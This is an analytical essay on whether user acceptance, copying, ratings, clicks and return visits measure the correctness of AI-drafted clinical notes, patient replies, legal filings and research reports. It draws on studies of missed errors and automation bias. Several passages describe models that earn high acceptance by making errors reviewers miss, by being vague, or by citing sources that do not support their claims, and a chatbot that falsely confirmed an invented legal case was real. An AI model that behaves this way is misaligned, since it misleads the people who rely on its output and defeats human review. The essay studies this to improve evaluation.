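Many users say they don't read everything. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a 2026 survey of healthcare professionals, found that respondents reported checking an average of 70% of AI-drafted documents line by line, even though 64% had come across a clinically relevant error. They used the tools mostly for discharge summaries and referral letters. The true share of documents that don't get a full check may well be higher than 30%, since few professionals like to admit that they sign things they haven't read.

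Users also differ a lot in how much they correct. *Ambient AI in primary care* covers 141 British general practitioners who use ambient scribes. 44% said they find errors in 10–30% of their notes. 41% said they correct nearly all their notes, while 16% said they correct a tenth or fewer. Measured by acceptance, this last group has the best drafts. These doctors may have simpler consultations, use a better product, or read less carefully, and the log would look the same in each case.

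A developer can sometimes rule out careful reading by checking how long a draft was open, because nobody reads a 400-word note in ten seconds. Confirming that someone did read a draft is much harder. A doctor who had a note open for two minutes may have read it carefully or may have been on the phone.

In *From authoring to editing*, Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) argue that human review protects the record only if the reviewer is competent at reviewing and actually does the review. They conclude that the published evidence on ambient scribes doesn't show whether either condition is met, because researchers have mostly measured time saved and clinicians' workload.

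### Errors that reviewers miss

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues tested whether physicians notice errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. They gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages each, with drafts to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes these as a misspelled medication name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes) as a stomach bug.

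PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* tested whether 20 physicians would correct the errors in four AI-drafted replies. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and the average participant missed two-thirds of them. Only five caught the error involving ketoacidosis. One physician corrected all four drafts, and the other 19 each "sent" at least one faulty reply. Afterwards, 90% of the participants said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

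Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft must have edited something else and left the error in place, and in a log they would look like careful reviewers.

This was a small simulation with only four errors, and physicians might be more careful in practice, when a real patient is waiting for the reply. On the other hand, errors in 4 of 18 drafts should have made an attentive reader suspicious. We would also need the share of the 14 sound drafts that physicians sent unedited to know how informative acceptance was. If that share was also about 40%, acceptance carried no information about these errors.

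*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies of AI replies to patient messages. In three of the live pilots, clinicians used between 12% and 20% of the drafts. In one of these, they used only 2.6% with little or no editing. This is good evidence that clinicians don't accept every draft, but weaker evidence that they catch errors, because they also gave tone and irrelevant content as reasons for not using a draft.

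How often reviewers catch errors varies with the task. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects published figures. In one study, twelve radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of the words missing from reports, with individual scores from 42% to 92%. In another, two physicians sorted medical texts into correct and incorrect with 81% and 69% accuracy. In a preliminary test reported in *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions in AI summaries, though they had the source document beside them and worked in better conditions than most users do.

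Omissions matter a great deal for ambient scribes, since they made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in three audits cited by Fox and colleagues. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, suggests that omissions are especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice what isn't there. However, the physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. It's not clear which finding applies better to visit notes.

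None of these reviewers had conducted the visits, so they lacked the memory of them that a doctor using a scribe has. That memory may not always help, though, because some scribe errors look ordinary. Fox and colleagues' audit of three commercial scribes found that two wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. The doctor knows that no examination took place, but a line reporting normal findings looks the same as it does in every other note. Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, gave another example in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*. Her patient said she could try to eat more meat for protein, and the scribe recorded the patient as a vegetarian.

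Raka and colleagues found no study that measured whether trainee doctors catch errors in the scribe notes they sign. They propose planting errors in notes from simulated visits, which would test reviewers who had met the "patient".

### What responsibility does and doesn't do

A professional who notices a serious error will nearly always correct it, but one in a hurry may leave a minor error alone. Of the British general practitioners who use scribes, 52% considered the errors they saw insignificant or minor.

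Legal responsibility also can't help with an error that nobody has noticed. At best it makes people check more carefully, especially for errors that could get them into trouble. One clinician Guo and colleagues interviewed prescribes drugs for overactive bladder, but the software's drafts made it look as if they were for recurrent urinary infections, which would have been inappropriate treatment. The clinician has a strong personal reason to correct that note. A mistake in the patient's family history could matter just as much to the patient, but it doesn't make the clinician look incompetent.

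The threat of legal action over AI errors is also fairly new. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, cites a September 2026 article on the body that handles negligence claims for the English health service, which had just received its first claims naming AI use as a possible factor. Half of the general practitioners in the British survey described themselves as "slightly concerned" about medicolegal risk. This gives clinicians some motivation to check, but probably not enough to make a tired person reread every line.

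### How often accepted drafts are wrong

The *detection rate* is the probability that a user notices and corrects an error that is present in a draft. Call it d, and let q be the *error rate*, the share of drafts that contain an error. For now, suppose that users edit only to correct errors and that they never mistake a correct draft for a wrong one. They then accept all of the correct drafts, a share of 1 − q, and they accept the wrong drafts whose errors they miss, a share of q(1 − d). The acceptance rate is the sum of the two:

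$$P(\text{accepted})=(1-q)+q(1-d)=1-qd$$

The share of accepted drafts that are wrong is therefore

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d)+1-q}$$

If 10% of drafts are wrong and users detect 30% of those, close to what Biro and colleagues found, users accept 97% of all drafts, and 7.2% of the accepted drafts are wrong, compared with 10% before review. Acceptance is therefore only weak evidence of correctness.

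The same calculation gives a rough estimate for patient messages. Hu and colleagues describe a simulation in which about 7% of GPT-4's replies to cancer patients carried a risk of severe harm or death. If clinicians caught a third of those and accepted the rest, about 4.8% of the accepted replies would still carry that risk. The 7% and the one-third catch rate come from simulations in different specialties, so this is only an illustration.

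Using acceptance to choose between models creates a bigger problem for developers. The acceptance rate, 1 − qd, depends on the product of the error rate and the detection rate, so a model can raise its acceptance rate by making fewer errors or by making errors that users don't notice. Suppose model A's typical mistake is a wrong drug name, which doctors usually spot, while model B tends to leave out warnings.

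| Per 1,000 drafts | Model A (q = 0.10, d = 0.8) | Model B (q = 0.15, d = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 100 | 150 |
| Errors that users catch | 80 | 30 |
| Accepted drafts | 920 (92%) | 970 (97%) |
| Accepted drafts that are wrong | 20 (2.2%) | 120 (12.4%) |

Model B is wrong more often than Model A and leaves six times as many errors in the final texts, but it still has a higher acceptance rate. With a detection rate of 20%, B would have to be wrong in more than 40% of its drafts before its acceptance rate fell below A's. Training on acceptance would favour B for the same reason, and some kinds of training make errors harder to notice, which lowers the detection rate further.

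Real users also edit for taste. If they do this to the same share t of correct and wrong drafts, the acceptance rate becomes (1 − t)(1 − qd). The share of accepted drafts that are wrong stays the same, because these edits reduce the number of correct and wrong accepted drafts by the same factor. But they make acceptance rates harder to compare, since a model can raise its rate by matching users' preferred headings without making fewer errors.

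### The cost of checking

So far the detection rate has been a fixed number, but users partly choose it, because checking takes effort. In a simple model, a user checks a draft only if

$$p\,s\,L>c$$

where p is the user's estimate of the chance that the draft contains a serious error, s is the chance that a check would find it, L is what missing it would cost the user, and c is the cost of the check. It helps to measure L and c in the same units, such as minutes of the user's time.

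Suppose a doctor would give up 300 minutes to avoid missing one serious error, and a check finds 80% of such errors. A check takes 4.5 minutes, the average time clinicians needed to edit a draft note in simulations covered by *For the record*. If 2% of drafts contain a serious error and the doctor knows this, the expected benefit of checking is 0.02 × 0.8 × 300 = 4.8 minutes, slightly more than the check takes, so the doctor checks. If the developer then halves the error rate to 1%, the expected benefit falls to 2.4 minutes and the doctor stops checking.

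So the better model leaves more errors in the record. With the old model, 2% of drafts had a serious error and the doctor missed a fifth of them, so 0.4% of final notes were wrong. With the new model, 1% of final notes are wrong. Yet acceptance rises from 98.4% to 100%, which makes the change look like a complete success.

Doctors don't actually do this calculation at the end of a clinic. They are more likely to check the medication list closely and skim the rest, so checking should decline gradually instead of stopping all at once. The direction of the effect is the same either way, because people have less reason to look for errors when they expect fewer of them.

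The model also helps explain who is likely to check least. L is the loss to the *user*, and a mistake can harm the patient far more than it harms the doctor. Time pressure raises c. Andrews warns that hospitals may respond to the time scribes save by expecting more work, which leaves less time for review. Trainees may be in the worst position, because they have the most to gain from signing quickly and are still learning to spot errors. Raka and colleagues cite a study of 8,581 clinicians in which scribe users saved an average of 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled time, while resident physicians saved 94.

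Acceptance therefore favours drafts that are easy to approve, and a model can make them so without making them correct. One way is to be vague. Rheumatologists told Guo and colleagues that the software often reduced their discussion of specific side effects to a general mention of "risks". That mention contains nothing false for a doctor to correct, and filling in the detail means more typing. Another way is to make claims that are slow to check. If a research report cites a real paper for a claim the paper doesn't support, the user has to read the paper to find out, and many will move on after seeing a plausible title.

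Tools that make drafts easier to check lower the acceptance rate. After their study of hospital course summaries, Small and colleagues worked with Epic to add citations to the drafts, so that a clinician can click from a statement to the original clinical note. This seems good for patients. If 10% of drafts are wrong and citations raise the share of those that clinicians catch from 30% to 60%, the share of accepted drafts that are wrong falls from 7.2% to 4.3%. But acceptance also falls, from 97% to 94%, so a developer who tracked only acceptance would conclude that the citations had made the product worse.

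Some evidence suggests that this kind of help works. When Bedi and colleagues highlighted source passages that their system judged important and probably missing from the summary, clinicians' detection of omissions rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, and review took no longer. These results come from the same small preliminary study, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### Automation bias and habit

People may also check less than their own interests would justify. *Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's output and check it less than one should. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in clinical decision support. William Small, who led the study of hospital course summaries, told Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* that AI can convince clinicians that its output is correct. The doctors in the study didn't know the source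 of the summaries, so deference to a machine can't fully explain why the AI's summaries ended up with more errors after editing. Polished text may have led them to check less, whoever they thought had written it.

Sánchez describes a clearer experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Expertise helped a good deal, but very experienced readers still rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

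This experiment used a simulated AI with a far higher error rate than one would expect from a product in clinical use, and no patient depended on the readings. The results are therefore a poor guide to everyday practice, but they show that professionals can follow bad advice on a task they know well.

Missing information can mislead people too. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. Their median sensitivity on cancers that the AI had missed was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had its prompts. Someone reading an orderly draft summary may likewise think there was no problem because the summary doesn't mention one.

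Training doesn't seem to be a complete remedy. In one trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy could consult a language model on six cases. For half of them, the model's advice contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases, and this group reasoned less accurately than the other. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. In another experiment, the same wrong advice did about as much damage when physicians thought it came from a human expert, so the problem may partly be how people treat confident advice in general.

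It is less clear whether checking declines as people get used to a tool. Biro and colleagues suggest that their participants may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. The first ten correct suggestions in the mammography experiment may have had the same effect, but the experiment had no comparison group without them. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, regular users trusted the output more, and people with more trust checked less completely. This could be because checking declines with use, or because trusting people both adopt these tools sooner and check them less.

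The closest evidence on whether checking declines over time comes from colonoscopy. Sánchez cites a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists before and after their clinics introduced AI that flags possible growths. In procedures done without the AI, the share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This suggests that people may come to rely on AI and become less vigilant themselves. But the study covered only the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after, changes in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall, and the endoscopists were not reviewing anything the AI had written. A decline in checking is plausible and would be easy to test by planting occasional errors in the same users' drafts over several months.

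### Invented citations in court filings

Legal drafting is a hard test for the acceptance argument. Lawyers sign what they file, judges can punish them for false statements, and anyone with access to a legal database can check in about a minute whether a case exists. If responsibility guaranteed careful review, invented citations would almost never reach a court.

The best-known counterexample is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in the federal court in Manhattan. In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for the plaintiff, used ChatGPT for legal research and wrote a filing that cited several decisions it had invented. His colleague Peter LoDuca, who signed the filing, later testified that he had read it for flow and obvious grammatical mistakes. He hadn't looked up the cases. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions and told the judge, who eventually fined the two lawyers and their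 firm $5,000.

LoDuca did read the draft, so the first premise held in a sense. But he read it for style, and the invented cases had no stylistic flaws. Schwartz said he hadn't realised that ChatGPT could make cases up. In the model above, his estimate of p was close to zero, and when p is zero, no penalty makes checking worthwhile. Schwartz had even asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the answer was yes.

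That excuse has since become less convincing, but the filings have continued. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, mostly false citations. By late 2025 it held more than 500 cases from many countries, and it has grown since. Many involve people who represent themselves, to whom an argument about professional review doesn't apply, but plenty involve lawyers.

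Nobody knows how many filings lawyers drafted with AI over the same period, so the database can't give an error rate. It also leaves out invented citations that neither the other side nor the judge noticed, and those that the lawyer removed before filing, so it can't give a detection rate either. A rising count could reflect wider use of AI, more suspicious judges, or worse checking. The cases do show that professionals sometimes pass on invented material even when it is easy to check and they face the penalty personally.

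### When acceptance is informative

Defenders of acceptance can reply that none of this makes it useless. Where errors are easy to see and expensive for the user, people will catch most of them, and an unedited draft really is likely to be correct. This is right, and a little algebra shows how much it depends on the detection rate. Written as odds, the earlier formula becomes

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{accepted})}{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{accepted})}=\frac{q}{1-q}\,(1-d)$$

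If users catch a fraction d of errors, the odds that an accepted draft contains an error are 1 − d times the odds for all drafts. Catching 30% of errors lowers the odds by 30%, and catching 90% lowers them by 90%. In the second case, a model that is wrong 10% of the time has errors in about 1.1% of its accepted drafts.

Detection rates that high do seem to occur. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If these are shares of notes, reviewers fixed about 88% of the faulty ones. Dictation errors are often easy to see, because a misheard word tends to make the sentence nonsensical and the person who dictated it knows what they said. The figure may still overstate how many errors busy doctors catch, since some dictation services have a professional transcriptionist correct the text first.

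Acceptance is likely to be informative when the error is visible in the text, the user already knows the right answer, and the user would soon face the consequences of a mistake. A lawyer will probably notice a letter addressed to the wrong client. A surgeon who has just examined a left knee will probably notice "right knee" in the summary of a short visit. An omitted warning does not reliably meet any of these conditions. The user also has to believe that an error is possible, as *Mata v. Avianca* shows.

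Acceptance can also help a developer compare two versions of the same model. If the versions make the same kinds of errors and the same people review them in the same interface, d should be about equal for both. The version with the higher acceptance rate then has the lower error rate, as long as edits for taste are equally common for both.

The difference may be very small, however. In the 2024 pilot at Davis, physicians left only 14.9% of notes unedited, so suppose that they change 85% of drafts for reasons of taste, whether or not the drafts contain errors. If they catch 30% of errors, cutting the error rate from 10% to 5% would raise acceptance from 14.55% to about 14.78%. To detect that change by the usual statistical standards, a developer would need about 390,000 notes from each version, which a company with Abridge's reported volume could collect in about three days. But acceptance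 could rise by the same amount with no fall in errors if the new version formatted its headings slightly more to doctors' liking.

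## Copying, ratings and continued use

Measuring edits or acceptance requires a final text to compare with the draft, and developers often don't have one. For example, a scientist might read an AI-written literature report, take what is useful, and write the paper in another program. The research tool's developer can still record whether the scientist copied a passage, rated the report or came back the next week. These signals are less direct evidence of correctness than an edit, because none of them shows what the user would have changed.

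### Copying

People rarely copy text they have no use for, but their uses can be very different, so copying a response doesn't necessarily mean they approve of it.

| Where the copied text goes | Why the user copied it | What this suggests about the text |
|---|---|---|
| A document the user is writing | To use the text, or to rewrite it | It was useful, at least as raw material |
| A search engine or database | To check a claim or find a cited paper | It was relevant, doubtful or both |
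| Another AI tool | To shorten, translate or criticise it | Very little |
| A message to a colleague | To share it, or to ask whether it is right | Very little |
| A complaint to the developer | To point out a mistake | It was probably wrong |
| A patient's record | The tool can't transfer the text itself | The user wanted a note |

The log entry looks the same whatever the user's reason for copying, though the copied passage gives some clue. Someone who copies only the title of a cited paper is probably about to look it up, while someone who copies three paragraphs probably wants the text. Copying also has an advantage over a rating because it identifies a particular passage and not just the output as a whole.

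The main public dataset on AI research tools doesn't show how common each of these uses is. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, released records from Asta, a research assistant run by the Allen Institute for AI. Neither the four user actions they studied nor the six files they released cover copying. Some users did paste whole paragraphs from their own drafts into their queries and ask for references to support them.

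Some clinical scribes are standalone applications, so clinicians have to copy each note into the health record by hand, according to *Beyond human ears*, a review of the risks of scribes. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) report in *Policy brief* that Doximity's free scribe works this way. Doctors who use such a product copy both good and mediocre notes, so the copy rate measures how often they use the software, not the quality of its notes.

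The developer may also be unable to see what a user does after copying the text. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, a study at St Vincent's Hospital Melbourne, the scribe software held the transcript and the uncorrected draft, while the corrected note was in the hospital's record. The researchers collected all three, but a developer with access only to its own software would see none of the corrections. A doctor who pasted a note and then fixed five errors would look the same to that developer as one who accepted it unchanged.

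Clinicians continue to copy text after they sign it. Sorin and Klang (2026) warn in *AI Scribe Safety* that later notes can repeat a scribe's mistakes, so that one wrong dose ends up in the next medication list too. The number of copies is weak evidence that the dose was right, though a developer who could see the copying might take it as a sign that the passage was especially valuable. A wrong dose also does more harm the more often people copy it.

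### Ratings

A rating is an explicit opinion, unlike copying or continued use, but a thumbs up or down doesn't give the reason for it. Users may give a thumbs up because the report was right, because it arrived quickly, or because they want to encourage the developers. They may give a thumbs down because they found an invented citation or because they disliked the layout.

The written feedback on Asta shows this mixture. One user complained that a report left out key details from a 2013 paper. Another wrote "too dense. I wanted bullet points", and a third called a report very good but wanted a historical component added. Some comments read like instructions to the tool, as if the feedback box were a chat window. The most common complaints were about missing depth and problems with citations, which are relevant to quality. Someone reading the comments can tell these kinds of feedback apart,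 but those differences are lost in a count of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Asta's users gave a thumbs up or thumbs down to fewer than 2% of reports. Users choose which reports to rate, so these ratings may be less informative than a random sample of the same size.

Suppose a tool produces 10,000 reports and 9,000 of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users rate 1% of the time and dissatisfied users rate 11% of the time, because annoyance motivates people more than contentment does. The tool then collects 90 thumbs up and 110 thumbs down, which together cover 2% of reports. Its dashboard shows 45% approval, although 90% of the reports satisfied the user.

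The error can also go the other way. If satisfied users rate 2.1% of the time and dissatisfied users 1.1%, perhaps because unhappy people simply close the window, the tool again collects 200 ratings. This time 189 are thumbs up, and the dashboard shows 94.5%. In general, if g is the share of reports that satisfy the user, and a and b are the chances that a satisfied and a dissatisfied user leave a rating, then on average

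$$\frac{\text{thumbs up}}{\text{thumbs down}}=\frac{g}{1-g}\times\frac{a}{b}$$

The developer sees the left-hand side but can't calculate g from it without knowing a/b. Collecting more ratings in the same way reduces the random error but leaves the bias unchanged.

Ratings are more useful for following a product over time. If a/b stays constant, a rise in the ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down means that more users are satisfied. But small interface changes can alter a/b. In the first example, if moving the thumbs next to the copy button led satisfied users to rate 2% of the time instead of 1%, approval would rise from 45% to 62% even though the reports were no better. Ratings also become scarce when a developer looks at a particular group of users. A group that accounts for 1% of the reports would supply two of the 200 ratings.

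A survey can reduce self-selection by asking users to rate every output in a sample. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians at one medical group assessed 494 of their own scribe notes. They rated 86.6% of the notes 4 or 5 out of 5 for accuracy, and 82.5% for thoroughness. These questions are much better than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down because they separate accuracy from tone. The scores still can't reflect errors that the clinicians missed, and this problem is more serious when developers use ratings as a reward in training, as some chatbot companies do.

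### Clicks in place of ratings

Because ratings were so sparse, Haddad and colleagues used clicks as their main measure of success. Their Asta Interaction Dataset contains 258,935 queries and 432,059 recorded actions from February to August 2025, all from users who had opted in. The queries went to two tools. PaperFinder returns a ranked list of papers, each with a short summary of why it is relevant. ScholarQA writes a report in several sections, with citations that open to show the supporting excerpt. Both tools link to papers' pages on Semantic Scholar, the institute's academic search engine. A report counted as a success if the user clicked at least one of these links.

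This choice makes some sense. Users clicked links on at least 15% of PaperFinder's reports, so clicks are far more plentiful than ratings. Among people who had already used Asta, a link click predicted their return at least as well as a thumbs up. Haddad and colleagues also had a language model judge the quality of ScholarQA's reports. Users clicked a link in 5.5% of the reports that the judge rated high and 3.8% of those it rated low. The return rates were 62.3% and 54.7%, respectively.

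The first difference is large in relative terms, but a developer can learn very little from it about any single report. If the judge rates half of all reports high, a click raises the chance that a report is one of them from 50% to 59%. No click, which is the case more than 95% of the time, lowers the chance to 49.6%. If the user came back, the chance is 53%. Averages over thousands of reports could still reveal a difference between two versions of a tool, if nothing else about them had changed.

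A bigger weakness is that no expert checked whether the reports were correct. The validation ties clicks to return visits, and ties both to an AI judge's ratings. Clicks and return visits could rise together for reasons unrelated to quality. For example, a researcher with a literature review due next month will probably click and return often. The judge's ratings might be a good guide to correctness, but they might also be higher for long, well-organised reports with many citations. More citations give the user more links to click, so ratings and clicks could rise together even if the extra citations were irrelevant. Haddad and colleagues are fairly modest about this result, and note that quality as the judge estimates it is only one influence on what users do.

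The researchers then use clicks to identify requests that Asta handles badly. In ScholarQA, requests for a particular citation format had 0.62 times the odds of a click, after allowing for other features of the query and the user's history. The researchers attribute this to ScholarQA's single fixed format, which prevents it from doing what these users ask. That is plausible, but someone who asks for Harvard-style references may well want finished text to paste into an essay, and may not intend to open the papers however good the report is.

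The meaning of a click also depends on the tool's design. Between users' first and fourth queries, the rate of link clicks in PaperFinder fell by 24%, while the rate at which ScholarQA users clicked on citations to see the evidence rose by 27%. Haddad and colleagues suggest that PaperFinder's users learn to get what they need from the list itself, while ScholarQA's users discover that they can check claims against the cited papers. This is more convincing than treating clicks as a measure of success in both tools, which would imply that PaperFinder gets worse as users gain experience and ScholarQA gets better.

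If the developers wrote better summaries for PaperFinder, its success rate as measured by clicks could easily fall, because users would have less need to click. More evidence clicks in ScholarQA could mean that users find the sources interesting or that they have stopped trusting the text. Opening a section was the most common action, but ScholarQA shows only a one-sentence summary of each section until the user opens it, so users have to open sections to read the report. The same report shown in full on a single page would produce no such clicks.

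### Return visits

People return to a tool because it helped them, because they have a deadline, or because their employer provides nothing else. They also return to try again when the first answer missed the point. They leave when the answers are poor, but also when they finish the project.

Some of these reasons show up in the Asta data. Among ScholarQA's users, 18.8% submitted a near-duplicate of an earlier query, typically within about 16 minutes. Many of these repeats made small changes, such as adding a format or a language. Haddad and colleagues define churn as the share of users with no subsequent query, so a person who asks again because the first report was useless counts as retained. About half of ScholarQA's users (50.5%) also reopened an old report, usually hours later. They probably found it worth consulting again, although some may have gone back to check a claim they had begun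 to doubt.

Users are much less likely to return after some failures. Only 10% of first-time users who met a system error came back, compared with 53% of those whose first visit went smoothly. That gap of 43 percentage points compares with 7.6 points between reports that the AI judge rated high and low, though the smaller figure isn't limited to first-time users. Speed also matters, relative to what people expect. Churn rose by a tenth when PaperFinder took more than a minute, while ScholarQA's users were no more likely to leave as long as their report arrived within five minutes.

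System errors are obvious, but a user may not discover a false claim in a fluent report for months, if ever. Retention can therefore be a very good measure of how reliably the software runs but a poor measure of whether its reports are true.

### Why clinicians keep using scribes

The people who use most professional tools don't pay for them. When a hospital buys software for its doctors, retention can refer to either the doctors or the hospital, and the two can differ greatly. Advisory Board's *AI scribes can save providers time, but are the costs worth it?* (2026) describes a study of 8,581 clinicians at five academic health centres, the one in which scribe users saved 13 minutes per eight scheduled hours. Of those clinicians, 1,809, about a fifth, chose to use a scribe. A vendor could report that it had kept all five centres as customers even though most of their clinicians didn't use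 its product.

Clinicians who do use scribes have good reasons to continue. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six health systems. After 30 days with a scribe, the share with burnout had fallen from 51.9% to 38.8%. The true effect may be smaller, because the study had no comparison group and the scribe's novelty may have contributed to the improvement over such a short period.

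Randomised trials give better evidence, and scribes did well in them too. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis, describes a trial that assigned 238 outpatient physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to Nabla or to their usual way of working. Both scribes significantly reduced the physicians' task load. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, a narrative review, reports lower exhaustion or burnout in two other randomised trials. It also mentions a trial in which time spent on notes fell by about 9.5%, even though the software made clinically significant errors that physicians had to correct.

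The evidence on time is weaker than the evidence on how clinicians feel. The meta-analysis's pooled result for documentation time was compatible with anything from a large saving to a moderate increase. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) cites another meta-analysis that found a clearer reduction in documentation workload, though from studies of generally low quality. The five-centre study (Rotenstein, 2026) found no significant change in the time clinicians spent on records outside working hours. Rebecca Andrews, the physician whose patient the scribe recorded as a vegetarian, told TechTarget that the time saved now goes into reviewing the notes.

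Large total time savings can amount to little per person. Ekstrom cites a report that Kaiser Permanente's scribe saved nearly 16,000 hours over ten weeks, but with more than 7,000 users, that is about 14 minutes a week each. Yet 70% of users said they felt less burned out. They may find it much more pleasant to talk to a patient without typing, even if their working day is hardly any shorter. That is a sensible reason to keep the tool, but it doesn't depend much on whether the notes are accurate.

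Researchers have mostly evaluated AI scribes by measuring efficiency and clinician satisfaction. Ekstrom examined six peer-reviewed evaluations of scribes in routine use. Five systematically measured efficiency and clinician satisfaction, but none made a structured comparison of how well AI and human notes preserved the patient's story. The sample was small and a single reviewer chose it, but the findings fit the wider literature. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, suggests a better practice in its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, which treats clinicians' satisfaction as a measure of usefulness and requires separate evaluations of accuracy and safety.

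### Why hospitals keep paying for them

Hospitals may not renew a tool just because doctors like it. Mac Boyter of KLAS, a firm that researches health technology, told Advisory Board's source that hospital executives accept that clinicians love the tools but add, "I need to see the money." According to Dai and colleagues, scribe companies that once promised to save doctors time have responded by also promoting their effect on revenue. One reason is that Doximity gives its scribe away, which makes it harder to charge for transcription alone.

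American insurers grade visits by complexity from level 1 to level 5 and pay more for higher levels, which the doctor's note has to justify. Bobby DuPre, a medical information officer at the health system FMOL Health, explained to the same source how a scribe raises the bill. A tired doctor may write just enough to support a level 3 visit. A scribe records everything discussed, and the fuller note may support level 4 or 5. The scribe may also suggest billing codes the doctor would have left out, and the doctor can use any time saved to see more patients.

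The best evidence on the size of this effect comes from *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of California, San Francisco. It compared 698 physicians who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not, before and after adoption. It measured billing in relative value units, the points American insurers use to price a physician's work. Adopters billed 1.81 more units a week than they otherwise would have, worth about $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare rates, and saw 0.8 more patients a week. Physicians chose whether to adopt, so some of the gain may reflect other differences between the physicians, although the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

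Other estimates vary widely. The five-centre study found about $167 a month per clinician, or $2,000 a year. *Administrative AI* (2026), a workshop report from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), cites a hospital system that gained $1,004 a month per provider, or about $12,000 a year. That figure comes from a report on customers of the scribe maker Suki, which Suki hosts on its own site, so the case may well be unusually favourable.

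Higher bills can come from more complete notes. Dai and colleagues point out that busy clinicians often leave out long-standing conditions and understate how difficult a decision was. A scribe that captures these makes the record more complete and the bill more accurate. But a diagnosis that the software wrongly adds can also raise the bill if nobody notices it. Holmgren and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase was accurate coding and how much was overbilling. They found no rise in denied claims, which is mildly reassuring, but an insurer can usually check only whether the note supports the bill, not whether it matches what happened during the visit.

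Insurers are convinced that AI scribes are costing them money. Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026) reports a PwC forecast that employers' medical costs will rise by 9% next year, with scribes and similar software among the largest causes. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement* describes a Trilliant Health analysis of six health systems that had announced they were using scribes. Billing at all six shifted towards higher-level visits between 2018 and 2024. The analysis is weak evidence about scribes, because much of that period predates their wide use and, as PHTI notes, the share of complex visits had been growing for a decade anyway.

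Some insurers have begun to pay less for these visits. Since October 2025, Cigna has automatically reduced many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one. If other insurers follow, the extra revenue could shrink, and some hospitals might cancel their scribes. The vendor's retention would then fall even though the quality of its notes had not changed.

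### Eleven scribes compared with human notes

The Veterans Health Administration's comparison of 11 AI scribes shows how far a popular tool's notes can fall short of those written by human clinicians. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the researchers recorded five standardised primary care visits and gave the recordings to the 11 scribes and to 18 human clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses. Thirty raters scored the notes in ten domains, such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation, without knowing who or what had written them.

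The human notes scored higher in all five visits, by as much as 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). The clinicians who rated their own notes in the medical group survey were far more positive, but they were judging whether a draft was good enough for their purposes, having just been spared the work of writing it. The blinded raters had no such stake and could compare notes of the same visit.

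This was a demanding test for the software. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, two of the visits involved accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the patient and clinician wore masks. The human writers knew they were in a study and may have written more careful notes than they would at the end of a clinic. They also hadn't conducted the visits, which should have put them at a disadvantage. The AI scribes' notes were unedited drafts, so the results don't measure how good the notes would be after a doctor had corrected them.

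A smaller comparison with ordinary clinical notes favoured the scribe instead. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, researchers scored 18 pairs of notes, each pair from the same outpatient appointment. The scribe's notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' 34.6, mostly because the scribe's were better organised and more thorough. The scribe scored slightly lower on accuracy, 4.67 out of 5 against 4.83, but with only 18 pairs this difference could easily be due to chance. Scribes may therefore produce tidier notes than a busy doctor but fall short of what a clinician can write with more time.

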